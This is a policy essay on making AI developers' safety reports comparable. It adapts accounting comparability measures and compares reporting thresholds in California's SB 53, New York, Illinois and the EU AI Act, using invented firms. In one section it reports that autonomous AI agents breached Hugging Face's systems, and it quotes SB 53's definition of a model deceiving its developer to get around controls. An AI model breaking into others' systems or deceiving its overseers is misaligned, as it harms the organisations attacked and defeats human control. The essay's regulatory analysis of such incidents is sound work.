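De Franco and colleagues objected to such measures because the researcher has to decide which methods to count and how to weight them, firms may apply the same method differently, and different methods may produce the same figure, as with the two ways of valuing inventory. *A Measure of Financial Statement Similarity* partly meets these objections by comparing the amount on each line as well as which lines appear, but equal amounts don't show that two firms measured the same thing.

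A count of shared fields has a further defect when applied to AI developers, because they differ in size. Suppose Orrery fills in 60 fields of a template and Tidewell fills in 25. Even if all of Tidewell's fields also appear in Orrery's report, the overlap is only 25/60, or 0.42. That figure would result from the firms' different roles and would not measure the quality of either report. If the rules instead require an answer to every question, as they did in the pilot of the second Hiroshima framework, the overlap is close to 1 for every pair of reports, however different the answers are.

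Colas and García Osma, in *A new measure of reporting consistency and comparability*, used a count that suits mixed groups better. They called an item typical if more than half the firms in an industry reported it that year, then counted how many typical items each firm left out and how many unusual ones it included. Listing no machinery therefore adds to a machinery maker's count but not to a bank's. A template designer could apply the same method to developers grouped by role. Tidewell's blank on training data would then be normal for an application developer, but a blank on how its product responds to suicidal users would stand out among crisis services.

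Their results also suggest that readers need help comparing firms. People downloaded a firm's annual report more often when its accounts departed from its own past. Colas and García Osma saw no such clear pattern when the accounts departed from those of the firm's industry, and they suspected that readers find these differences harder to spot. To notice that something is missing from one firm's report, a reader has to know that other firms usually include it. The measure covers only how statements are laid out, so a firm could include every typical item and still report the wrong figures.

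### Watching what readers do with the news

Information transfer provides another kind of evidence. When one company announces its earnings, share prices of other companies in the industry often move too, because investors use the news to revise their view of those companies. If accounts are comparable, investors should be able to infer more about one firm from another's results. Yip and Young, in *Does mandatory IFRS adoption improve information comparability?*, used the strength of this reaction as one of three measures, and Cascino and Gassen, in *What Drives the Comparability Effect of Mandatory IFRS Adoption?*, used it alongside two measures of the De Franco type.

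This approach is attractive because it starts with readers, the people comparability is supposed to help. However, two airlines' shares will both fall on news of expensive fuel even if their accounts have nothing in common. The problem is worse for AI products. If Orrery disclosed a fault and Tidewell's engineers then found it in their own service, the disclosure might have been clear and easy to apply, or both products might just run on the same model.

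### Giving two teams the same case file

AI risk has no counterpart to the stock return, because no market prices the danger of Tidewell's service each quarter, and a developer's share price depends far more on expected profits than on rare disasters. A template designer can still use the central idea of the 2011 measure, holding events constant, and can do so more directly. The test described here is a proposal modeled on the accounting work, not an established method, and its figures are invented.

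The designer writes a case file about one organisation, say Tidewell, containing the instructions it gives its model, the filter settings, the counsellors' rota, the documents Orrery supplied, the results of two tests and notes on several things that went wrong. The file should include some awkward facts, as a real case would. For example, the counsellors might work only on weekdays, one of the tests might predate the current model, and a user might once have received a dangerous answer but come to no harm. Two teams then fill in the template from the file without talking to each other. Since both teams have the same facts, any difference in their answers comes from the template or from how they read it.

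Suppose the template has 20 yes/no questions and the teams answer like this:

| | Team B: yes | Team B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Team A: yes | 10 | 2 |
| Team A: no | 2 | 6 |

They agree on 16 questions of 20, or 80%. But two teams that ticked boxes at random would also agree on some. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters, corrects for this. Each team said yes to 12 questions, or 60%. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time and both would say no 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, which makes 52% agreement by chance. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

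κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These teams got a little more than halfway from chance to perfect agreement, which is much less reassuring than the 80% figure.

Kappa needs care, especially with safety questions, because most firms will answer yes to most of them. Suppose the teams had both said yes to 16 questions and disagreed on the other four, with each team saying yes to two of those. They would still agree on 80% of the questions. But each would have said yes 90% of the time, so chance agreement would be 82% and kappa would be about −0.11. The case file would have contained too few real "no" answers to show whether the teams could recognise one, so the lower kappa would not necessarily mean the template was worse. A designer should therefore publish the full table of answers along with kappa, and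 should write case files in which a fair number of safeguards are missing.

Twenty questions are also too few for a firm conclusion. If the questions are independent, the 95% confidence interval around 0.58 is roughly 0.2 to 0.95. A designer choosing between two draft templates would want several case files and more than one pair of teams.

The four disagreements are probably more useful than the score because they show the designer which words to fix. Asked "Do trained staff review high-risk conversations?", Team A might say yes and Team B might say no because nobody does it at weekends. The teams might also disagree on "Have you had a safety incident in the past year?" if only one of them counted the dangerous answer that hurt nobody. Kappa also doesn't reflect that a disagreement over whether anyone was harmed matters more than one over whether the firm has a newsletter on AI ethics.

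The 2011 formula works almost unchanged for the numeric fields in the template. If one team counts four incidents in a file and the other counts seven, the gap is three, and the designer can average such gaps over several files. Free text is harder to compare because somebody has to judge whether two paragraphs mean the same thing, and judges disagree too.

### Checking that different facts give different answers

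High agreement on one file isn't enough to show that reports are comparable. Tidewell and Pennant both answer "yes" to the question about human oversight, so it would produce perfect agreement on either firm's file without distinguishing the two firms.

So the designer needs another version of the file in which eight safeguards are weaker. For example, the counsellors might be replaced by a manager who skims a sample of conversations on Fridays. New teams fill in the template from this version, and the designer counts how many of the eight changes lead to a different answer. A template with a kappa of 0.6 whose answers reflect seven of the changes would be more useful to a hospital choosing a crisis service than one with a kappa of 0.9 whose answers reflect two.

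Two teams from Orrery might agree because they share a compliance department and its habits. If a template is meant to work for both large and small developers, one team in each pair should come from a large developer and the other from a firm of a few people, and each pair should handle one file about a large organisation and one about a small one. If teams from small firms disagree with each other as well as with everyone else, the template probably assumes knowledge they don't have. The designer could also record the hours each team needed.

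Even a well-run test will tend to overstate how comparable real reports are. The teams get facts from the case file that a real firm would have to search for or could not obtain at all. They also have no reason to flatter an imaginary company, whereas real companies want to impress customers and regulators. If two teams cannot agree even under these easy conditions, real reports are unlikely to be comparable. Agreement would show only that the wording is not the main obstacle.

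### Outside tests as a substitute yardstick

Studying real reports requires an independent measure of the facts to replace the stock return, and outside evaluations are the obvious candidate. An evaluator who sent the same disguised requests to Orrery's and Tidewell's products would find the 19-point gap between them. Comparing the two reports could not reveal this gap, because both give a refusal rate of 99%.

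A single test gives only one point per firm, which is not enough to fit a line. De Franco and colleagues used 16 quarters of data, but four years is too long for AI products, which may change models several times in that period. An evaluator could instead run 16 different tests on each product in the same week and compare each result with the company's own figure. That would show whether one firm's figures are consistently higher than the evaluator's results.

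Outside tests also depend on judgement, because the evaluator has to choose the requests and decide what counts as a refusal. A company that knows the test in advance can prepare for it. Testing a chatbot also cannot show whether the company has a working plan for incidents or whether the person in charge of safety can stop a release. To check those things, an inspector would have to look at records and interview staff, which is far more expensive.

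A cheaper check for such questions is to put a few short invented cases, which survey researchers call anchoring vignettes, in the template itself. Every firm would say whether it would count each case as an incident. One case might describe a chatbot that recommended a dangerous dose of a medicine to a user who did not take it. If Orrery says yes and Tidewell says no, a reader knows that their counts of 40 and two incidents rest on different definitions. Firms may give the answer that makes them look careful and count differently in practice, so somebody would still need to check a sample of their records.

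A designer can also test whether the template helps readers make better predictions, much as the 2011 study judged comparability partly by whether analysts made better forecasts. The designer would give readers the safety reports of two companies and ask which product will do better on an outside test that nobody has yet run. If readers are right no more often with the new template than with the companies' old reports, the template has not helped them with that comparison, however well the answers agree. It would also be useful to let readers decline to answer, since the analysts who faced two sets of lease rules often made no forecast.

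## Deciding who must report, and on what

Two developers' safety disclosures can't be compared if only one of them has to report. Rule-writers have to choose which organisations must report, what event makes a report due and what it must describe. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting California's frontier AI law into practice, describes the choice of companies as one of the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

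That law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. California's governor signed it in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since passed close copies.

### Company, model, product or use

If each report covers a model, Orrery writes one report that every firm building on its model can refer to, but nobody describes Tidewell's filters or its counsellors' hours. If each report covers a product, Tidewell describes the service as its users meet it, but a thousand firms with products on Orrery's model would each have to write about the same training run, which none of them saw. A rule based on uses would separate Pennant's slogans from its job applications, even if the same tool handled both. A report on the whole company can cover matters that affect all its products, such as who has the power to stop a release.

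In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. They suggest that the rules could apply to companies that spend above a certain amount each year on AI research or computing power. They would keep some rules for models and uses but give them less weight. One advantage is that a company could not avoid the rules by not releasing its best model.

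But a rule for large developers would not cover Tidewell, whose risk comes mostly from how people use its service. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) argues that managing risk in the industries that apply AI matters as much as managing it in frontier models, and that frontier developers can't manage it alone.

California's law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework for the company and a transparency report for each model, and to report each serious incident confidentially to the state. Readers can therefore compare frameworks across companies and compare reports on individual models. This was often impossible in the first Hiroshima round, where each respondent chose its own unit of reporting. However, none of California's units covers a product that one firm builds on another firm's model.

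### What makes a report due

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law's text, copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines deployment as making the model available to a third party, but giving it to an outside tester does not count. Each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. If Orrery treated every monthly update as substantial and a rival treated only models with new names that way, Orrery might publish twelve reports in a year and the rival only one, even if their models had changed equally often.

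Release is easy to check because customers can see it, but it comes late for a model that a company has already used for months in its own research. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so they may help officials compare developers but don't help customers or researchers.

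The earliest trigger for reporting is training. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed, or will cross, the Act's compute threshold, so the notice can be due long before release. An early report can include tests of unfinished versions of the model, but further training may change the results.

Which incidents a developer must report depends on how the law defines an incident, and a case in July 2026 showed how narrow SB 53's definition was. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents responsible ran on its models, including an unreleased one, which it had been evaluating internally. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argued in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is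 Not Mandatory* that the case showed a need for better rules on sharing information.

SB 53 counts four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) that leads to death or bodily injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident
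- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A break-in at another company that injures nobody and costs less than a billion dollars could therefore count only as deception of the developer. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI case "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, thought the governor's veto of an earlier, broader bill was a mistake.

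OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen it. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, the company asked for the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. It proposed defining these incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

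The new definition matters at least as much as the earlier trigger. SB 53's incident rule is not limited to released models, and the state's reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. If legislators extended the law to training but left the four kinds of incident unchanged, a similar break-in could still go unreported. OpenAI's definition would cover it, and the word "could" in that definition would also cover near misses. But the definition fits the July case rather closely, and it would not cover a model in training that gave a tester working instructions for a biological weapon.

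SB 53 defines a critical safety incident a second time in its section on whistleblowers. This definition includes unauthorised access to model weights that causes property damage, even if nobody is hurt. An employee may therefore have legal protection because she handles incidents that her employer does not have to report.

### What each threshold tracks

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert working group, sorted possible thresholds by whether they measure the developer, the cost of the model, its capabilities or its effects. The group, whose principles the legislature cited in SB 53, preferred training compute among the cost measures but advised combining it with others. It doubted that general measures of a company's size would work well. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, with the first recommendations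 due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that it will be covered, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It tracks the cost of training and, more loosely, the model's abilities. A developer can plan the figure in advance, but outsiders usually have to estimate it. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) explains what the measure misses. As training methods improve, developers can match an older model with much less compute. They can also train a small model to imitate a large one (distillation). Reasoning models use much of their compute when answering questions, which a training total leaves out.

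A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. No model on the market had crossed 10²⁶ operations when the US government first used that figure in 2023. The research group Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold is also easy to avoid. A developer that planned to use 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations could stop at 0.99 × 10²⁶, about 6% fewer, and would probably lose very little capability.

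Revenue and headcount thresholds would both exempt Tidewell. Revenue indicates whether a company can afford the paperwork, and officials can check it against audited accounts, at least for listed companies. But a revenue threshold would miss a laboratory that has raised $2 billion from investors and sells nothing yet. Headcount serves a similar purpose but is easier to game, because a firm can use contractors or let AI do more of the work.

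The number of users indicates how many people a fault could reach. But companies count users differently, and a developer whose model runs inside other firms' products may not know how many people it serves. A user threshold would also miss a service with 3,000 users who are all at risk of suicide. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission considers reach among several criteria when deciding whether a model below the compute threshold still poses systemic risk. The Act presumes a high impact once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

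An organisation's role in the supply chain is a good basis for choosing which questions to ask it, as the second Hiroshima framework does, because role indicates what the organisation knows. But role is a poor guide to danger. Tidewell and a maker of recipe apps are both application developers, though the dangers they pose are different.

Measured capability is the threshold closest to the hazard that frontier laws are meant to control. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, develop and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. But a developer learns its model's capabilities only by testing, often after paying for training. A company that tests less thoroughly will find fewer dangerous capabilities, so the threshold could reward weak testing unless someone else runs the tests.

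Type of use is the only one of these thresholds that would reliably separate Tidewell from the recipe app. It is also the easiest to evade by relabelling, since a firm could call its crisis service a "wellness companion". It does not work well for Orrery, which cannot list everything that 200 million people do with its model. A sensible rule would use capability or compute to decide who must file a model report, and type of use to decide who must file a product report. Size would affect only how long the report has to be.

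### The lines in four laws

None of the four laws below combines thresholds in quite that way. The three state laws cover only developers of frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The full duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU (general-purpose models) |
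|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁵ for presumed systemic risk |
| Revenue line for full duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 | August 2025 |

A committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 in 2025 to avoid overburdening start-ups, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final law raised the threshold to $500 million and created a lighter tier for developers that exceed only the compute threshold. For each model, these smaller developers must publish their website, a way to contact them, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. They don't have to report on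 testing. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators, so readers can't use the reports to compare safety across the two tiers.

In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that outside analysts thought only a few models had passed the compute threshold. The legislature recognised in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that it might then need to pass another law.

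New York's original RAISE Act was somewhat broader, since it covered distilled models and had a separate threshold of $100 million in compute costs. Amendments signed in March 2026 replaced both with California's wording. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities and requires large developers to file a statement of who owns them.

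Illinois followed in July 2026, when its governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Large developers there will have to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make them easier to compare in bulk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is also the only one of the three states to require yearly independent audits. All three states limit the main fines to large developers, so smaller developers face little penalty for ignoring their duties.

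*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that required transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument for leaving developers some freedom in how they manage risk, but a fixed compute threshold is also a detailed rule and will become outdated as AI changes.

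The EU's AI Act covers more developers. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to prepare technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model and publish a summary of its training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. The Commission's guidelines treat training compute of roughly 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Above 10²⁵, the Act presumes systemic risk, and the provider also has to evaluate the model, manage its risks and report serious incidents. A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation.

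Small firms get no general exemption from these duties, but the Act's preamble calls for simpler ways for small and medium-sized enterprises to comply, to avoid excessive cost. Small developers therefore still have to disclose information about their models, whereas a state revenue threshold exempts them from most of the disclosures readers would want. The EU's lower compute threshold has critics, however. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected in October 2026 to a draft federal bill with the same 10²⁵ threshold, saying it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

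### Four firms under the four laws

Larkfield, a fourth invented firm, is a start-up with 40 employees and $15 million in revenue. It spent most of its investors' money on one training run that passed 10²⁶ operations, and it sells the resulting general-purpose model mainly for translating business documents. Tests show that the model is worse at hacking and biology than older models that anyone can download, so Larkfield is fairly low-risk as well as small.

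The table assumes that all the duties have started, that Orrery crosses both state thresholds and that every firm does business in all four places.

| Firm | California | New York | Illinois | EU model rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orrery: large, high risk | Framework, full model reports, internal-use summaries, incidents | Same, plus ownership statement | Same as New York, plus yearly audit | Documentation, training-data summary, risk evaluations, incidents |
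| Larkfield: small, low risk | Seven-item model report, incidents | Same | Same | Documentation and training-data summary; the rest unless it rebuts the presumption |
| Tidewell: small, high risk | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Pennant: large, low risk | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The laws in all four places require a report on Larkfield's translation model, but none requires one on Tidewell's crisis service. A hospital choosing a crisis service could read about the underlying model, but these laws would not require the service to disclose whether its counsellors work at weekends. The EU's separate rules for high-risk uses start later than its model rules. They would cover Pennant's tool if the personnel department used it to sort job applications, and they might cover Tidewell if its software decided who needed emergency care first.

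The revenue line can also change a firm's duties when its model has not changed. If Pennant bought Larkfield, the supermarket's revenue would count toward Larkfield's because the two would be affiliates, and Larkfield would become a large frontier developer. It would then need a safety framework and full risk summaries for the same translation model. If Larkfield instead stayed independent and its sales jumped to $900 million in 2027, it would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028, because the laws use the previous year's revenue.

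Tidewell could also come closer to the reporting threshold by downloading a frontier model and training it a little further on crisis conversations. California and New York define a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, the required compute, so a little further training does not seem to count. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which Tidewell could never afford.

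### Firms that stay below the line

Accounting researchers have found that some companies keep themselves small to avoid reporting. They usually detect this by looking for bunching, an excess of firms just below a reporting threshold. If firms are spread smoothly by size, about as many should fall just below the threshold as just above it. If 130 fall below and 70 above, around 30 have probably kept themselves below it.

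Bernard, Burgstahler and Kaya (2018), in *Size Management by European Private Firms to Minimize Proprietary Costs of Disclosure*, studied private firms whose reporting and audit duties depend on their assets, sales and number of employees. They found that firms bunched just below the size thresholds, and concluded that these firms were trying to keep information from competitors. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found the same pattern among listed American companies, where many rules apply once the shares held by outside investors are worth more than a set amount, such as $75 million. From this bunching, they estimated that disclosure and governance rules cost the median listed company 4.1% of its market value. The estimate reflects what managers would give up to avoid the rules, so it may include their dislike of scrutiny as well as the cost of paperwork.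 They also found that these costs explained only a small part of the fall in the number of listed companies.

Bunching just below the $500 million revenue threshold is less likely to be a serious problem for AI. A fast-growing developer would have to turn away customers to stay below it, and few would do that to avoid writing a framework. The compute threshold is a bigger worry because developers lose little by stopping a training run slightly early. Legislators could reduce this incentive by phasing in duties between, say, 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ operations, though that would be harder to explain and would give readers more kinds of report to compare.

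An exemption can be worth having even if some firms stay small to qualify for it. Suppose a rule exempts 1,000 small firms, each of which would have spent $300,000 on a report worth $100,000 to its readers. The exemption saves $300 million in costs and loses $100 million in information. If 20 other firms stay small to qualify, at a cost to the economy of $2 million each, the exemption loses another $40 million. The net gain is still $160 million.

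The calculation changes if the firms differ in risk. Suppose ten of the 1,000 run crisis services, and each of their reports would be worth $20 million because it could prevent deaths. The lost information would then be worth $299 million, and the exemption would leave everyone $39 million worse off in total. Abolishing it would force the other 990 firms to write reports that cost more than they are worth. Requiring reports only from the ten crisis services would cost those firms $3 million and give readers information worth $200 million.

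## Choosing which questions go to everyone and which only to some

Once a rule-maker requires Orrery, Tidewell and Pennant all to report, it has to decide whether they should answer the same questions. It can give every organisation the same template or write a separate one for each class of organisation. It can also ask everyone a common core of questions and add modules, which are further questions for organisations of a particular role, size or risk.

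### The case for each design

A single template is the simplest to run and the hardest to game. Nobody has to decide which class a firm belongs to, so Tidewell would gain nothing by relabelling its crisis service. Readers can also compare a firm's answers before and after its business changes. If Tidewell began to train its own model, its answer on training data would change from "none" to a description in the same box.

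Sending every question to every developer makes the form long and full of questions that don't apply to the firm answering. Forcing different firms into the same categories can also mislead readers. *Are Financial Statements More Comparable When GAAP Restricts Managers' Discretion?* found that accounts tend to be less comparable under accounting rules that leave managers less discretion. The effect was strongest where the underlying transactions differed, because the rules made them look too similar.

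Separate templates avoid this, and the best argument for them is that readers rarely compare developers in different classes. Nobody chooses between Orrery and Pennant the way a hospital chooses between crisis services. EFRAG, which drafts the EU's sustainability reporting standards, once considered a single standard for all small and medium-sized firms, listed or not. It explained in a presentation that its boards had decided a form simple enough for very small firms could not include the minimum that investors in listed firms need. The same conflict arises in AI, where an official worried about biological weapons needs far more from Orrery than Tidewell's six employees could write.

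A core with modules suits firms that have more than one role. Orrery trains models and sells a chatbot, so it would fill in the core once and add two modules. The design's weakness is that every class of firm has a reason to push the difficult questions out of the core. For example, the few facts that California requires from frontier developers of every size include nothing about testing.

Too many modules would also leave each firm with few others for comparison. The Partnership on AI tailors its guidance for model developers to three bands of capability and four ways of releasing a model, for up to 12 combinations. If 24 developers were spread evenly across all 12, each would share its combination with one other developer.

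### What a common method gains and loses

Fang, Iselin and Zhang (2017), in *Consistency As a Path to Comparability*, built a mathematical model of how far a regulator should push firms towards the same methods. The final version, *Consistency as a Means to Comparability*, appeared in 2022. In the model, two firms each report one number, r, which is the true figure v plus an error. The regulator makes both firms measure a share m of the figure by a common method, which produces the same error η at both. Each firm measures the rest by its own method, with its own error ξ:

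rᵢ = vᵢ + m × η + (1 − m) × ξᵢ

The regulator picks the m that leaves readers least uncertain about the true figures after seeing both reports. If m is 1, subtracting one report from the other cancels the shared error and gives the exact difference between the two firms. Fang and colleagues call this kind of gain "spillover", because each report helps readers understand the other. However, a firm's own method might have described it better, so its report may be less informative when read alone.

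The table shows how the balance shifts in the model when each error has a variance of 1. The middle columns give the remaining variance in a reader's estimate of one firm's true figure, so lower is better.

| Firms' true figures | No common method | Only the common method | Best mixture | Common share in best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, variance 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 70% |
| Correlation of 0.5, variance 1 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 50% |
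| Unrelated, variance 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 53% |

When the firms' fortunes move together, readers can already learn about one from the other, so a shared method adds less and the best share falls from 70% to 50%. When the true figures vary more, readers know less about each firm beforehand and rely more on its own report, so that report's accuracy matters more. Part of the advantage of a mixture in this example comes from averaging, since two independent errors partly cancel.

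Fang and colleagues tested both predictions on American firms from 1996 to 2013, using option prices just after the annual results to measure how uncertain investors still were. When a firm's comparability was one standard deviation higher, uncertainty was lower by 3.45% of its average, a modest effect. The effect was weaker for firms whose shares moved with their industry and for firms with volatile shares, as the model predicts. The team measured comparability with the De Franco score, which is less reliable when returns are volatile, but got similar results after replacing stock returns with cash flows.

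The point about correlation applies best to AI. A thousand products built on Orrery's model share its weaknesses, so readers would learn little more from a thousand answers to the same questions about that model than from one. It is better to ask Orrery those questions and ask each product's maker what it added. The point about volatility also seems right for products that change every few months, because their makers need room to explain what is different. Fang and colleagues also showed that firms left to themselves would not choose the best mixture, because each ignores what its report reveals about the others. That is a reason for someone other than the developers to set the core.

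Other assumptions fit AI badly. Readers in the model know how large the errors are and how closely the firms are related, but nobody knows either for AI risks. Fang and colleagues left out changes in firms' incentives to make themselves look good. They also assumed that errors follow a bell curve, whereas the harms that matter most at Orrery are rare and enormous. The regulator in the model gives both firms equal weight, though a safety regulator should care much more about misjudging Tidewell than about misjudging Pennant. The model also concerns how to measure something that both firms have, so it can't be used to decide whether Pennant should answer a question about biological weapons at all.

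### The EU's short form for small suppliers

The most complete precedent for a core with modules comes from sustainability reporting. Since a change of law in 2026, the EU has required full reports only from companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. Those companies must also report on their suppliers, so they used to send suppliers long, overlapping questionnaires. Smaller firms can now use a voluntary standard with two modules, set out in EFRAG's *2026 Voluntary Standard* (2026).

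The basic module has 11 disclosures, such as energy use, work accidents and fines for bribery. The comprehensive module adds nine that banks and large customers are likely to want. A firm must state which option it has chosen and complete the whole module. The firm can refer to another document instead of repeating its contents, as long as readers can get both at the same time and place. If a fact has not changed since last year, the firm can say so and point to the previous report. According to Forvis Mazars' *Getting started with the EU sustainability reporting standard for voluntary use*, the standard has 20 disclosures, compared with roughly 300 separate items of information in the revised mandatory standards.

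The standard also limits what large companies can demand from small ones. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Directive 2013/34/EU* (2026) calls this limit the "value chain cap". A large company preparing its sustainability report may require only the standard's essential items from a supplier with up to 1,000 employees. It can ask for more, but it must point out the extra questions and tell the supplier of its legal right to refuse them. The cap doesn't affect requests under other laws. The regulation took effect on 24 September 2026, and the cap applies to financial years from 2027, according to XBRL's *Voluntary sustainability standard and value chain cap enter EU law*.

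A similar cap would protect Tidewell from having to answer ten different questionnaires from ten hospitals. But it wouldn't help Tidewell with its bigger problem, getting information from Orrery. An AI template would also need a floor, the minimum information that every model supplier must give the firms that build on its model.

Two other features of the standard would need to change for use in AI. Firms with ten or fewer employees may skip several of the harder items, including energy use, and the cap for them is lower. It is reasonable to excuse a small shop from reporting its electricity use, but the same rule in an AI template would excuse Tidewell because of its headcount. Under the standard, readers are also supposed to assume that a missing "if applicable" item doesn't apply, so they can't tell when a firm has simply forgotten the question.

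EFRAG's first draft asked small firms to work out which topics were material, meaning important enough to report. EFRAG dropped this step after consulting small firms and banks, because it was a heavy burden and because banks and customers would get more standardised answers without it. For AI, this suggests that the template's designer should decide which risks a crisis service must cover, rather than letting each service choose.

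EFRAG (2024) also published a study, by the consultancies Syntesia and Prometeia, of what an earlier version of the standard would cost. Dropping the analysis of materiality accounted for the largest savings, up to more than half of some firms' first-year costs. The consultants combined interviews, a survey and a field test to reach these estimates per firm:

| Type of firm | Answering one customer's or bank's request | Basic module, first year | Basic module, later years | Both modules, first year |
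|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | €2,100 | €3,500–4,500 | €2,000–2,300 | €8,500–9,500 |
| Medium | €7,100 | €7,500–12,800 | €3,500–6,000 | €17,500–22,800 |

A micro firm that gets one request a year would save nothing by using the standard. With two unrelated requests, it would spend €4,200 a year answering them, which is roughly what the basic module costs in the first year and about twice what it costs in later years. The firm saves money only if its customers accept the report in place of their own questionnaires. Most firms that received requests in 2023 received only one, and the consultants expected the standard to raise total costs in its first year.

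Full reports cost far more than reports under the voluntary standard. Prometeia's *CBA of Amended ESRS* (2026) put the first-year cost under the EU's original mandatory standards at €287,000 for companies with fewer than 10,000 employees and €1,972,000 for larger ones. Independent checks made up about 40% of the cost for the smaller companies and half for the larger ones. Small firms that use the voluntary standard don't need these checks, which explains part of the difference in cost.

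These figures cover what reports cost. There is much less evidence on whether the reports help anyone compare firms. Campaign groups consulted for the study expected a shared standard to make comparison easier, but the study did not test this. The investors' association Eurosif (2026) warned that the standard had to be precise enough to keep useful information reaching investors, since far fewer companies now have to report in full. Researchers could test whether the standard makes comparison easier by giving bank staff sets of old questionnaires and new reports from the same firms and comparing their judgements.

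### Shorter accounts and larger platforms

An older example of separate templates is the IFRS for SMEs accounting standard, which the IASB issued in 2009 for companies with no duty to account to the public, such as most unlisted firms. Eligibility depends on who relies on the accounts, not on size, so a very large family company can qualify while a small bank usually can't. The standard leaves out subjects such as earnings per share and simplifies others.

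Some of the simplifications change the figures. Suppose two companies each buy a rival for €1 million more than its identifiable assets are worth, an excess accountants call goodwill. One uses full IFRS, so it tests the goodwill every year and writes it down only if it has lost value. The other uses IFRS for SMEs, so it spreads the goodwill over its useful life, deducting €100,000 a year from profit if that life is ten years. The same purchase therefore leaves their annual profits €100,000 apart, unless the first company has to write its goodwill down.

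In 2024 the IASB also issued IFRS 19, which lets certain subsidiaries of larger groups disclose much less while still measuring everything under full IFRS. Their profits therefore stay comparable with those of companies that report in full. A designer of an AI template should likewise shorten the form for small firms by removing questions, and keep the same definitions in the questions that remain. Tidewell might skip the detailed analysis of each incident, but it should count incidents the same way Orrery does.

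The EU's Digital Services Act adds duties as online services become larger and more public. Providers must report once a year on how they moderate content. Those that host users' posts must also report the notices they receive about illegal content. Online platforms add figures on disputes and suspended users. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and break down their moderation staff by language. Small and micro enterprises are exempt unless they run one of these very large platforms.

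At first each company chose its own layout and categories. In November 2024 the Commission adopted common templates. Providers had to collect data in this format from July 2025, and the first reports to use it came out in early 2026. The templates use the same categories of illegal content for every tier and set the dates each report covers. Larger platforms therefore fill in the same table as smaller ones, with extra rows, and readers can compare the rows that both fill in.

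### The forms that AI developers already fill in

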